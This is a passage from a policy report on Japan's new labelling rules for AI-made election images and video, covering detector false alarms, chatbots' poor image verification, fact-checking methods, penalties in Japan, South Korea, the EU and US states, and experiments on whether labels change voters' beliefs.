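Companies usually report much better figures for their own detectors. ScamAI advertises accuracy of about 95%, yet it flagged 40% of the real images. Its co-founder told NewsGuard that such tools generally need high-resolution images. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that resizing and compression can cause false alarms. This is a serious weakness because most campaign pictures reach fact-checkers through social media. According to Furuta, the detector company Pangram reports 99.96% accuracy on 1,200 AI-generated images, but a test on AI images alone cannot measure false alarms.

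The light edits matter most for Japan. The tools flagged them in 47 of 75 checks, correctly, since AI had altered the pictures. But the act's exemption for minor alterations would probably cover many of these edits. A detector can therefore correctly flag a candidate's portrait that AI has brightened, but that doesn't show the portrait needed a label.

### A false-alarm calculation

A detector with a seemingly low error rate can still make many mistakes when most images are real. Suppose people post 100,000 campaign images, 10% of them made with AI, and a platform's detector catches 90% of the AI images but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9,000 AI images and 4,500 real ones, so a third of the flagged images would be real.

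- Of the 10,000 AI-made images, it catches 9,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 90,000 real photographs, it flags 4,500.
- It flags 13,500 images in all, so a third of its warnings would be wrong.

The result depends heavily on how common AI images are and how often the detector raises a false alarm. In each row below, the detector still catches 90% of the AI images.

| AI-made share | False-alarm rate | AI images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Wrong flags |
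| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 10% | 13.3%, as in NewsGuard's test | 9,000 | 12,000 | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |

A platform could have people review every flagged image before it shows a warning. At five minutes each, 13,500 images would take 1,125 hours. Finishing within a nine-day assembly campaign would take 16 people working eight hours every day. Google could afford that, but a fact-checking group or the individual who runs a small designated platform could not. It is more realistic to use a detector to choose which widely viewed pictures to examine first, and to use other evidence to decide whether they were made with AI.

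### Asking a chatbot

Many people skip these tools and ask a chatbot. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, used AI tools to create election fakes, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a raid on a voter registration drive. They then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves.

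The centre published a follow-up test on 5 October, after California had begun requiring companies to put digital labels in the images their AI generates. The chatbots still failed, and Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, explained that most of them do not check for the labels. A chatbot may therefore call an image authentic even when the file contains a label showing that it was made with AI.

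The same chatbots did well with written claims. All six that the centre tested refused to endorse false election claims, even under pressure. A voter who has had sensible answers from a chatbot about voting rules could easily put too much trust in its opinion of a photograph.

AI-generated video is no easier to identify than images. Chomnalez and Marchl reported in *AI Fools Itself* (January 2026) that three leading chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of prompts when the visible watermark was missing. Gemini recognised images made with Google's AI in all five tests, probably because it can check for the SynthID watermark.

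Without such a signal, chatbots tend to judge an image by how natural it looks. In *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, Novak (2026) asked Claude about an AI image of President Trump with an aide, and Claude cited the consistent lighting and correct hands as signs of a real photograph. Malformed hands used to give AI images away, but correct hands are now weak evidence that an image is real.

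### Checking source, place and time

Ordinary checking starts with where a picture came from. A fact-checker searches for earlier copies, finds the first account to post it and asks that person for the original file. The fact-checker then tries to work out the place from shop signs, buildings or the layout of a room, and the time from the weather, the shadows, a candidate's published schedule or other people's pictures of the same event. The fact-checker can also call someone who was there.

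This method can succeed where software fails. In the Philippines, people asked a chatbot about a viral picture of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. The chatbot failed to recognise the picture as a fabrication, although it had generated the picture itself. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) describe how their news agency, AFP, traced the picture to the person who had made it. They also report a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which seven chatbots all failed to establish the origin of photojournalists' pictures. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes the test in full.

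A fact-checker can sometimes show that a post is false before knowing whether AI was involved. In December 2026 more pictures circulated of Trump kissing a woman, again supposedly his assistant. ZeroGPT rated one "93% real", while SynthID.com found an OpenAI watermark. The claim about the assistant was false whichever tool was right, because anyone who compared the woman with photographs of the assistant could see that she was someone else, as *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) noted.

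Tracing a picture to its maker, or matching it with independent footage of the same event, gives about the strongest proof available. Failing to trace or match a picture is much weaker evidence that it was made with AI, because a genuine photograph of, for example, two people in a plain meeting room may contain nothing that anyone can match.

### The Michigan election party photograph

On the night of the American midterm elections in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a staff writer at The Free Press, posted a photograph on X of a woman's shoes and handbag at the election party of Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. Reingold wrote that she had spotted Valentino heels, a Chanel bag, Rolex watches and other designer items there. Critics took her to mean that El-Sayed's supporters were rich and out of touch.

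*Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people soon noticed a glossy sheen on the photo. Vanity Fair's fashion writers found that the bag did not match any Chanel had sold and the shoe straps had holes the real design lacks. SynthID's checker flagged the image as created or edited with an OpenAI tool, and Pangram's detector also flagged it as AI-generated or AI-edited.

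Reingold then said she had used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen the picture. She wrote that the woman was real and was wearing those items, and added, "The observation holds." The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* objected that ChatGPT had added invented details to the image, which ordinary editing does not have to do.

Her admission established that she had used AI, but whether the picture was misleading depends on what it was meant to show. It misrepresented what the camera saw. Furuta reports that Craig Silverman of Indicator compared it with the original and found that ChatGPT had distorted the image as well as brightening it. The picture may still have been sound evidence that one guest wore expensive shoes. One woman's accessories are weak evidence about El-Sayed's supporters in general, and would have been just as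 weak in an untouched photograph.

The critics also disagreed about what to call the picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Picture Perfect* described it as "AI-generated", while Silverman questioned whether that was accurate for an edited photograph. For Japan, Furuta asks whether a brightness adjustment that also warps the objects in a picture would still count as minor. The watermark does not show how large an edit was, because it gives the same result for a small correction and for an added person. The best evidence is the original file, which perhaps only the photographer has.

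### Real footage dismissed as AI

During the Iran war in 2026, false claims spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. He posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Social media users ran it through Hive, an AI detector, which gave a 96.9% probability that AI had made it. They presented the result as proof that he was dead.

According to Blachez and colleagues, comparison with other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed that the video was real. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background, which seems to have misled the detector. Checking the café's interior was more useful than debating the detector's percentage would have been.

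A politician can also dismiss real pictures as fake without using a detector. In July 2026, when a Fox News reporter asked Trump about images of missile fragments at an Iranian school that American forces had bombed, he replied that they might be AI-generated. There was no evidence that they were (Novak, 2026, *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*). Researchers call the benefit liars get from such doubts the liar's dividend, and it grows as fakes become more common.

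Fact-checkers therefore need to be as careful about declaring a picture fake as about declaring it real.

### What is possible in a one- or two-week campaign

Much of the useful work has to happen before the official announcement. Research institutes could test detectors on Japanese campaign photographs, including retouched portraits and compressed copies downloaded from X or LINE, and publish the false-alarm rates so that newsrooms know in advance which tools to avoid. Fact-checkers could collect telephone numbers for campaigns and election commissions and ask candidates' staff to keep their original photographs and videos.

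Nobody can check every contest in April 2027, but groups of local papers could divide suspicious pictures among themselves, as six newspapers did with videos in Okinawa. Their reporters know the streets and the candidates. University researchers can track which pictures are spreading and send the papers the important ones.

Suppose a photograph spreads on the evening of 6 April 2027, showing a prefectural assembly candidate taking a gift-wrapped box from a builder in a restaurant. A fact-checker saves the earliest copy she can find and checks it for a provenance record and a watermark. She finds neither, so she knows little more than before. A detector gives a 70% likelihood that the image was made with AI, which is not enough to publish.

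The next morning she asks the candidate's office where he was and calls the restaurant. Its manager sends pictures of the room, which has a window where the photograph shows a shelf. A local reporter has time-stamped video of the candidate speaking across town that evening, and the builder says he has never met the candidate. By the afternoon of 7 April, more than three days before the vote, she can report that the meeting in the picture did not happen as described. She may never learn whether AI made the image, and her article should leave that open.

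Checking the picture would be harder in a village election with a five-day campaign and no local newspaper, or if the picture appeared the night before the vote. She could then publish only what she had established, for example that the first account to post it was two days old and had not supplied the original.

Furuta, who edits the Japan Fact-check Center, wants platforms that issue AI warnings to show users the basis for them and how accurate the method is. He also asks whether people will be able to challenge a wrong verdict and get it corrected quickly, for instance when a real photograph carries an AI warning or a candidate uses a detector's result to accuse a rival of fabrication.

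## What happens when a label is missing, in Japan and under laws with penalties

Japan will not punish anyone merely for leaving the AI label off a campaign video, or for breaking the new duty not to spread falsehoods about candidates. But a fake video can break older laws, some of which carry prison sentences, and the candidate it shows can ask the platform to take it down. Most of these routes are slow compared with a campaign of a week or two, so lawmakers and experts disagree about whether the new duties need penalties of their own. South Korea, many American states and the European Union have adopted penalties.

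### Why there is no penalty

Japan's election law lists its crimes in a separate chapter, and breaking a duty set elsewhere in the law is a crime only if that chapter covers it. The amending act changes Articles 243 and 244 in that chapter but adds no offence to either. It deletes three offences, all connected with the old e-mail rules.

Two of the deleted offences cover missing information. Until March, anyone who sends a campaign e-mail without the required sender details, or an e-mail attacking a candidate without contact details, risks up to a year's imprisonment or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The Diet could have modelled the labelling rule on these offences, but it followed the rule for websites, under which leaving out contact details has had no penalty since 2013.

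The duty not to spread falsehoods, in the new first paragraph of Article 142-7, is broader than the labelling duty. It applies to anyone who uses the internet in connection with an election, and it covers text, sound and pictures, whether or not AI made them. It also covers flattering falsehoods. The duty's main practical effect may be indirect, because large platforms must reduce the harm from certain kinds of information, which clearly include posts that break this duty. A candidate suing over a false post could also cite the breach, but a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

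### The offence of publishing false statements

Article 235 of the election law is much older and does carry penalties. Its second paragraph punishes anyone who publishes false or distorted facts about a candidate to stop that person from being elected. The maximum penalty is four years' imprisonment or a fine of 1 million yen. In a leaflet, the city of Kobe warns voters that this includes social media posts and urges them to check information before spreading it.

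In 最高裁判所 (1963), Japan's Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove both that the statement was false and that the accused knew it was. The lower court had reasoned that anyone guilty of defamation in such a case must also be guilty of this offence. The Supreme Court called that reasoning a mistake but upheld the conviction because the evidence supported it.

In another case, published by Japan's courts (裁判所), prosecutors appealed the outcome of a trial over election leaflets and lost. The accused had believed and relied on widely circulated newspaper and magazine articles. The appeal court held that carelessness was not enough, even if the leaflets were false.

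This rule distinguishes the person who made an AI video from the people who shared it. Someone who instructs an AI tool to show a mayor taking a bribe knows the scene is invented. A voter who reposts the video can say she believed it, which is more plausible if the fake is convincing.

An AI label does not settle whether someone has committed this offence, because a video can make a false accusation even with a label, and an AI picture can show something true without one. But a clear label might help the accused argue that he was not presenting the scene as fact.

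The offence also protects people who are planning to stand. Someone who publishes a fake of a likely candidate the evening before the official announcement may therefore be committing a crime, even though the labelling duty does not yet apply.

The first paragraph of Article 235 covers false claims made to get a candidate elected, about such things as the candidate's career, party membership or endorsements. The maximum penalty is lower, at two years' imprisonment or a fine of 300,000 yen. A fake video of a famous footballer endorsing a candidate would probably qualify. It is doubtful whether the January 2026 video of invented elderly women praising Sanae Takaichi would, since the women did not depict specific people.

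For candidates, the other consequences of a conviction may be worse than the sentence. A winner who is guilty of either offence loses the seat, and a conviction normally also suspends the right to vote and to stand for election for several years.

### Defamation

A candidate can also rely on defamation law, which applies all year. Under Article 230 of the Penal Code, anyone who publicly alleges facts that damage another person's reputation risks up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Prosecutors can bring a case only if the victim complains.

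Unlike in the election offence, the prosecution does not have to prove that the allegation was false. If the allegation concerns a candidate, the accused can escape punishment by proving that it was true.

Victims can also sue for damages. The lawyer Ryoji Mori (2013) explained the defence in a civil case in *ネット選挙運動の解禁とプロバイダ責任制限法の実務*, a set of slides for internet providers. The statement must concern a matter of public interest, the speaker must have a public-spirited purpose, and the statement must be true or the speaker must have had good reason to believe it. According to Mori, even a candidate's private life often counts as a matter of public interest, and a speaker who wants to attack someone can still have a public-spirited purpose. Most disputes about candidates are therefore likely to depend on whether the statement was true and how carefully the speaker checked it.

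A reporter who investigated thoroughly may have a defence to defamation even if the story proves wrong, but a voter who reposts a shocking video after watching it once has a much weaker one. Defamation law may therefore apply to careless reposters whom the election offence does not cover.

| Rule | What it covers | Does honest belief excuse it? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling duty, Article 142-5 | A missing AI notice | The text has no such exception | None |
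| Duty not to spread falsehoods, Article 142-7 | False or distorted facts about a candidate that damage an election's fairness | The text has no such exception | None |
| False statement against a candidate, Article 235(2) | False or distorted facts, published to stop someone's election | Yes | 4 years or 1 million yen |
| False statement for a candidate, Article 235(1) | False claims about career, party, endorsements and similar matters | Yes | 2 years or 300,000 yen |
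| Criminal defamation, Penal Code Article 230 | Public allegations that damage a reputation | Only with good grounds | 3 years or 500,000 yen |

### Candidates' faster route to removal

Punishing the person who posted a video does not take it offline, so a candidate who wants it removed usually has to ask the platform. As Mori explained, the platform normally does not know whether an accusation is true. It may face a claim for damages from the victim if it leaves up a defamatory post, or from the poster if it deletes a lawful one.

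The platform law eases this problem by protecting companies from the poster's claim in certain cases. Normally a company asks the poster whether he agrees to removal, and if he does not object within seven days, it can delete the post without owing him anything. The wait is two days when a candidate or party complains about campaign material or opposing material.

A council of industry bodies explains the procedure in a handbook for providers, *「公職の候補者等に係る特例」に関する対応手引き* (2025):

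1. The candidate gives the platform the address of the post, states that it damages her reputation and that it is campaign or opposing material, and explains the damage. She also proves her identity.
2. The platform checks that she is a candidate and that the post dates from the campaign period. It does not have to decide whether the post is really defamatory.
3. It passes her complaint to the poster and asks whether he agrees to removal.
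4. If he has not objected after two days, counted from the day after the question reaches him, the platform may remove the post.

The procedure allows the platform to delete material but never requires it to. If the poster objects, even in one line, the platform loses this protection and has to judge the complaint itself.

A platform can skip the wait if the post lacks the contact details that the election law requires. A missing AI label does not allow this, although extending the exception would have been an obvious way to give the label some force. The amending act only updates the article number in that rule.

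The shortcut is also less likely to help against posts on social media than against an anonymous website. According to the handbook, a social media account counts as contact information if people can use it to reach the poster, so an anonymous X account that accepts messages may satisfy the rule.

The two-day procedure does not cover complaints about privacy or copyright. It also does not cover posts made on voting day, because the campaign period ends the day before. A fake attack video posted that morning still needs an AI label, but the platform has to give the poster the usual seven days to respond.

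The amending act leaves open whether a post made before the campaign counts as "distributed" during it. Under the handbook's reading of the platform law, a post that simply stayed online does not count, but one that its author updates or someone else newly quotes during the campaign does. If the same reading applies to the labelling duty, people who repost an old fake after the announcement have to label it, while the original poster does not.

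### One fake video in a seven-day campaign

Suppose a city elects its mayor on 25 April 2027, after a campaign from 18 to 24 April. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday 20 April, an anonymous account on X posts a realistic AI video of a candidate promising a builder that she will close the city hospital and sell him the land. The video has no label, and the text beside it tells people not to let her win.

The poster has broken both new duties. If he knew the scene was false, he has probably committed the election offence too, and she has a good case for defamation. The timetable below assumes that she and X both act quickly.

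| Date | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| Wednesday 21 April | She posts a denial, complains to the police and sends X a removal request. X checks her identity and questions the poster. |
| Thursday 22 and Friday 23 April | The poster has two days to object. |
| Saturday 24 April | If he has not objected, X may remove the video. This is the last day of the campaign. |
| Sunday 25 April | People vote. |
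| Wednesday 28 April | The ordinary seven-day limit for X to answer her removal request runs out. |
| Weeks or months later | A court may order removal or help her identify the poster. Any prosecution follows. |

Even with this good result, the video stays online for more than three days. Early voting starts the day after the announcement, so some people who saw the video will already have voted. If X takes an extra day to check her papers, it cannot use the two-day procedure until voting day.

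Under the same assumptions, the procedure cannot deal with a fake posted in the last four days of a campaign before voting day. It can deal in time with fakes posted in the first 13 days of a 17-day governor's race, the first five days of a nine-day assembly race, the first three days of this mayoral race, or the first day of a five-day village election.

Her denial, or action by X under its own rules, would be faster. If the video breaks those rules, X can remove it or add a warning within minutes, without waiting for the poster's answer, but Japanese law does not require it to do so in this case. Her denial would be stronger with evidence, such as proof that she was elsewhere when the meeting supposedly took place.

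The criminal law is most useful if the police later trace the account to a rival candidate who won, because he would lose the office if convicted. If they trace it to a resident who acted alone, the resident may be fined, but the election result will not change.

### The argument over penalties

One argument for penalties starts from this timetable, since a campaign can gain from an unlabelled fake at once and, under the amending act, loses at most some credibility. AFP reported that Japanese media had questioned how effective the rules would be without penalties. J-CAST summed up the bill as having no penalties and leaving matters to companies. Its interview with Kazunori Kawamura, the election specialist who considered the bill a stopgap, ran under a headline calling for a framework for cooperation among election commissions, police and platforms.

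However, penalties deter only people who expect to be caught. An honest campaign will probably add the label anyway, and foreign trolls and anonymous users have little to fear from the law even if it includes penalties. Anyone who knowingly fabricates a candidate's crime already risks four years in prison, so a fine for omitting the label would add little deterrence.

A penalty for a missing label would add more to existing law for fakes that are misleading but hard to call false statements about anyone, such as invented supporters or artificially enlarged crowds. Campaigns have an obvious reason to use these fakes, and the older offences may not cover them. An official would only need to show that AI had made the picture and that the label was missing.

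Opponents mainly worry that ordinary voters will stop campaigning. Tetsuya Shiokawa of the Communist Party feared this even without a penalty. He warned against limiting elections to "a few special people" and wanted voters to have more good information, not just more rules. The bill's sponsors likewise cited freedom of expression as their reason for not punishing platforms.

This worry also influenced the 2013 rules on e-mail campaigning, when the parties kept voters out partly to spare them accidental criminal records. The AI rule is shorter than the e-mail rules but not much clearer on points such as what counts as "minor" retouching, and it makes no exception for people who do not know that AI was involved. If it carried a criminal penalty, voters could in theory be punished for reposting a fake they believed was real.

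Lawmakers could write a narrower penalty that applies only to candidates, parties and the firms they pay, and only when they knew that AI had made the picture. Most voters would then not risk a penalty. Election officials could first tell the campaign to add a label and fine it only if it refused. But a campaign could then post a fake, wait for the warning and add the label after most people had seen it.

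Shiokawa also objected to official control of political debate through the minister's guidelines. The sponsors promised that the parties would agree on the guidelines' content beforehand. This answers part of the objection, but it gives less protection to small parties and independents if they are not included in the talks.

Punishing falsehoods carries a greater danger of official control than punishing missing labels. If a campaign falsely claims that a mayor ruined the city's finances, someone in authority has to rule on those finances before the claim can be punished, in the middle of the campaign. Punishing a missing label requires an official to establish how someone made a picture, which is often difficult but does not involve taking a side. Kawamura's complaint that the law has no standard for what is false is therefore a better argument against penalizing falsehoods than against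 penalizing missing labels.

According to AFP, the business daily Nikkei suggested that Japan wanted to avoid the kind of friction with Washington that European fines on platforms had caused. This could help explain why the act does not fine foreign platforms over their choice of measures, but not why a Japanese party faces no fine for its own unlabelled video.

Among the possible penalties, the strongest case is for fining campaigns that knowingly leave off the label. Candidates and parties are easy to identify, have staff who can learn the rule, and gain the most from breaking it. The case for penalizing voters who repost unlabelled images or video is the weakest.

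### Would the planned AI law revision change this?

On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined penalties for a different statute, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. The government wants to submit a bill soon, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Nothing in the reported plans would make unlabelled AI videos punishable.

The revision concerns companies that provide advanced AI services, apparently including OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have to guard against cyberattacks, make their systems refuse to help with things like biological weapons, and report serious incidents. People who only use AI would face no penalties, according to a Kyodo report carried by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026).

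In an earlier outline, dated 18 November, the working group rejected a general law on all AI risks and left other problems to existing statutes and guidelines, 日本時事新聞 reported. It also rejected direct punishment for developing or using AI. A company would face a penalty only for ignoring a demand for a report or an official instruction on safety.

The labelling duty uses the definition of AI in the AI Promotion Act, so a change to that definition would affect which pictures need a label. That definition is not among the five subjects that the November outline listed for legislation.

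The outline also contains some evidence relevant to the debate over penalties. The current AI law lets the government investigate AI companies but does not punish them for refusing to cooperate. The working group wrote that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated, and this was one of its reasons for proposing penalties. A few months earlier, the Diet had passed an election law that relies largely on voluntary compliance.

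### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has gone much further than Japan. Its Public Official Election Act covers presidential, parliamentary and local elections. Article 82-8, as in force from March 2024, bans making or distributing realistic AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even with a label. Outside the 90 days, campaigners may use such material if they clearly mark it as artificial.

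| | Japan, from March 2027 | South Korea, version of March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 90 days before a vote | No special ban | Ban on realistic AI campaign material, even with a label |
| Labelling duty | Campaign material, and opposing material from the announcement through voting day | AI campaign material outside the 90 days |
| Sound without pictures | Not covered | Covered |
| Penalty for breaking the ban | Not applicable | Up to 7 years' imprisonment, or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won |
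| Penalty for a missing label | None | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won |

South Korea's ban is easy to understand and removes most arguments about the size and wording of a notice, but it also prohibits harmless uses. In the last three months before an election, a candidate cannot use a realistic AI scene of a flooded street to explain her drainage policy, even if she labels it clearly. The January 2026 video of Takaichi's invented supporters would have been illegal in South Korea even in its original, labelled form.

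The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, and the National Election Commission found 388 violations involving deepfakes before the parliamentary election that April. For the presidential election of June 2025, the commission made more than 10,000 removal requests, according to J-CAST. That is roughly 170 a day over the 60 days between the previous president's removal from office and the vote.

These figures show that such material appeared online despite the threat of seven years in prison. They can't be used to estimate how much more would have appeared without that threat, because AI tools improved a lot between the two elections, the commission may have searched harder, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of post. A removal request also doesn't mean that anyone was prosecuted or even identified.

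The Korean commission's most useful power may be that it can go to platforms directly. In Japan, the two-day procedure begins only after the candidate or party has noticed the post and assembled the paperwork. Kawamura's proposed cooperation between election commissions, police and platforms would bring Japan somewhat closer to the Korean system, even without a ban. But around 1,000 Japanese elections are due in April 2027, many run by small local commissions, so handling a caseload like Korea's would take a lot of staff.

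### The European Union's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people and organisations that make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they used it. The rule covers images, sound and video year-round, not just during elections. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it is more likely to apply to a party than to a voter. Obvious satire and fiction need only a less intrusive notice. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. National authorities enforce the rule, but it has applied for only four months, which is too short to judge how well they do so.

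### Disclosure laws in American states

Penalties vary widely among the American states that require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Wisconsin can fine a campaign group up to $1,000 for each violation. In Florida, omitting the disclaimer from certain deceptive advertisements is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail.

The laws also differ in what they cover and when they apply. Texas prohibits some deepfake videos outright, but only in the 30 days before an election. The National Republican Senatorial Committee posted its AI video of James Talarico on 11 March 2026, almost eight months before the November vote. Tennessee's law covers only deepfakes that impersonate candidates.

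#### The rulings against California

In September 2024 California enacted a strict law that later failed in court. It prohibited materially deceptive election content for the 120 days before a vote, and let candidates and others sue over such content. Parody was legal only with a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued on the day the governor signed the law.

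Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, just over two weeks later. He thought the state had a real interest in protecting elections, but that the law restricted far too much speech. He also objected to the disclaimer, which had to be in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. On Kohls's video, it would have filled the whole screen.

In August 2025 Mendez struck down the law itself as a violation of free speech. That month he also ruled against a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He based that decision on a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

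The rulings did not concern California's separate requirement for political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements. That rule is closer to Japan's, since it requires a notice but does not restrict content. American decisions do not bind Japanese courts, and Japan's constitution allows election rules that would be struck down in the United States, such as the ban on door-to-door canvassing. But the problem of oversized disclaimers is relevant to anyone who wants the Japanese ministry to prescribe a format, because requiring too large a label can effectively prohibit the video.

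California's lawmakers were still trying to regulate AI in campaigns in August 2026, according to *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). The article opens with an advertisement in which Governor Gavin Newsom operates a robotic party machine that picks his successor. The advertisement might not need a label under the Japanese rule, because few viewers would believe the machine was real.

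#### Compliance in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the largest test so far of disclosure laws with penalties. Furuta reported that campaigns and other groups had spent more than $187 million on the 289 AI-made or AI-altered advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 29 October. The project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 election cycle. Republican candidates and groups accounted for over 90% of the 2026 total.

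Campaigns disclosed AI slightly less often in states with an AI law than in states without one. The laws differ in what they cover, and Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, pointed out in Japan Today's *AI ads are popular in 2026 midterms* that some advertisements may have appeared before their state's law existed. Compliance could therefore be better than it looks. But if penalties had a large and immediate effect, one would still expect campaigns to disclose AI noticeably more often in states with a law.

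Ridout was surprised that campaigns disclosed their use of AI where no law required it. He thought whether they did might depend on the consultant or production firm. If so, Japan may get more labels by teaching the law to the few companies that make campaign videos for many candidates than by warning each candidate about it.

A dispute in New York shows what enforcement can look like. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, released a 43-second advertisement in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walk through a park and make themselves look bad. Small text throughout named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor, but the advertisement lacked the AI disclosure that New York law requires. In August the state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about his use of AI in advertisements. Identifying the people responsible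 is usually the hardest part of such a case, but it was easy here because sponsorship law required the campaign to put its name on the screen.

The effect of a fine also depends on its size relative to campaign spending. The 289 advertisements cost an average of about $647,000 each. A $1,000 fine is less than 0.2% of that, so a rich campaign could treat it as a minor expense. Japanese candidates spend far less and can buy almost no online advertising, so even a modest fine would hurt many of them more. They already risk losing their seats for knowingly publishing a fake about a rival, but not for publishing an unlabelled image or video that shows an empty hall filled with AI-made supporters.

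## Whether labels change what voters believe

Even if every campaign labelled its AI pictures correctly in April 2027, the labels would help only if they affected the people who saw them. Researchers usually test this by randomly showing people the same post with or without a label and comparing their answers. The results can look contradictory, partly because different experiments measure different effects.

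| Possible effect | What researchers ask or count |
| --- | --- |
| Noticing the label | Do viewers remember it, or mention it when they explain their answers? |
| Believing the content less | Do they think the event in the picture took place? |
| Being persuaded less | Do their opinions of a policy or a person still shift? |
| Trusting the candidate less | Do they think worse of the person who used AI, or of the person in the picture? |
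| Trusting unlabelled content more | Do pictures without a label seem more authentic? |

A label can have one of these effects without the others. A viewer who sees a labelled AI scene of a flooded shopping street may accept that the scene isn't real and still agree with the candidate that the town needs better drains. That is reasonable, because the candidate's argument doesn't depend on it being real. But if a labelled fake shows a mayor taking a bribe, the pictures are the only evidence. Viewers who know they are fake have no reason to think worse of the mayor, though some may do so anyway.

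Viewers also have to work out what the label implies. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that a source label puts an item in a category without giving any evidence about it. The category "made with AI" includes both honest illustrations and depictions of invented crimes.

### Noticing the label

Yuya Shibuya's laboratory at the University of Tokyo ran the experiment most relevant to Japan under an internal affairs ministry programme. *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* reported the results in March 2026, almost four months before the Diet passed the labelling rule. Of the 5,443 participants, 1,285 were in Japan and the rest were in the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia.

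The researchers used commercial AI tools to turn true and false claims from fact-checkers' articles into short social media videos. One group saw the videos with a small "AI-generated" label in the lower left corner, similar to TikTok's. A second group saw a more prominent message before and after each video, and a third saw no warning. Everyone then rated the videos' accuracy on a seven-point scale.

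The small label had no detectable effect on these ratings. The message lowered them, but neither warning made people better at telling true videos from false ones. The label made people 2.18 percentage points more likely to answer "can't say", which was already the most common answer to the false videos. The researchers could not tell whether this increase came from careful thought or from avoiding the question.

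The researchers also collected 7,580 written explanations of people's ratings. Only 33 mentioned a warning, and one of those was in Japanese. Nine of the 33 came from the group that saw no warning, where "message" often meant the content of the video. But people can respond to a warning without mentioning it. The prominent message lowered ratings even though only 12 explanations in that group mentioned a warning, the same number as in the label group.

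People may also forget or misremember where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image. Afterwards, many of those shown the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. People who believed they had seen an AI image rated the news outlet about ten percentage points lower, whether or not they were right.

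### Belief in what the picture shows

Labels that people take in can reduce belief, usually by a modest amount. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image that had circulated online. The post carried either no label or one of several warnings. After a distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

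In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was generated by AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

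Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. People share things for reasons other than belief, such as amusement, so a label could reduce belief in a fake without slowing its spread much.

A German experiment found a larger effect and no advantage for the stronger wording. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect*, 2026) showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics, and asked whether the events in them had really happened. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. However, the text under both labels mentioned AI, so the experiment mainly tested whether adding "misleading" made a difference.

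The Japanese rule requires only a statement that AI was used, so the results for "AI-generated" labels are the relevant ones. Few campaigns would call their own pictures misleading, although a platform could use stronger words in its own warnings.

Labels can also reduce belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images made participants less willing to believe and share political news posts even when the posts' claims were correct. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found the same problem among 1,354 people in the United States and Europe. In Japan, a correct label on an AI reconstruction of a real flood could therefore make some voters doubt that the flood happened.

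In other experiments, reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images made people think humans had played a smaller part in creating them, but did not change how truthful the images seemed or whether people intended to engage with them. Participants apparently understood the labels and did not treat them as a verdict on the content, which is arguably the right reading, since the labels describe only how an image was made.

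### Persuasion after people accept the label

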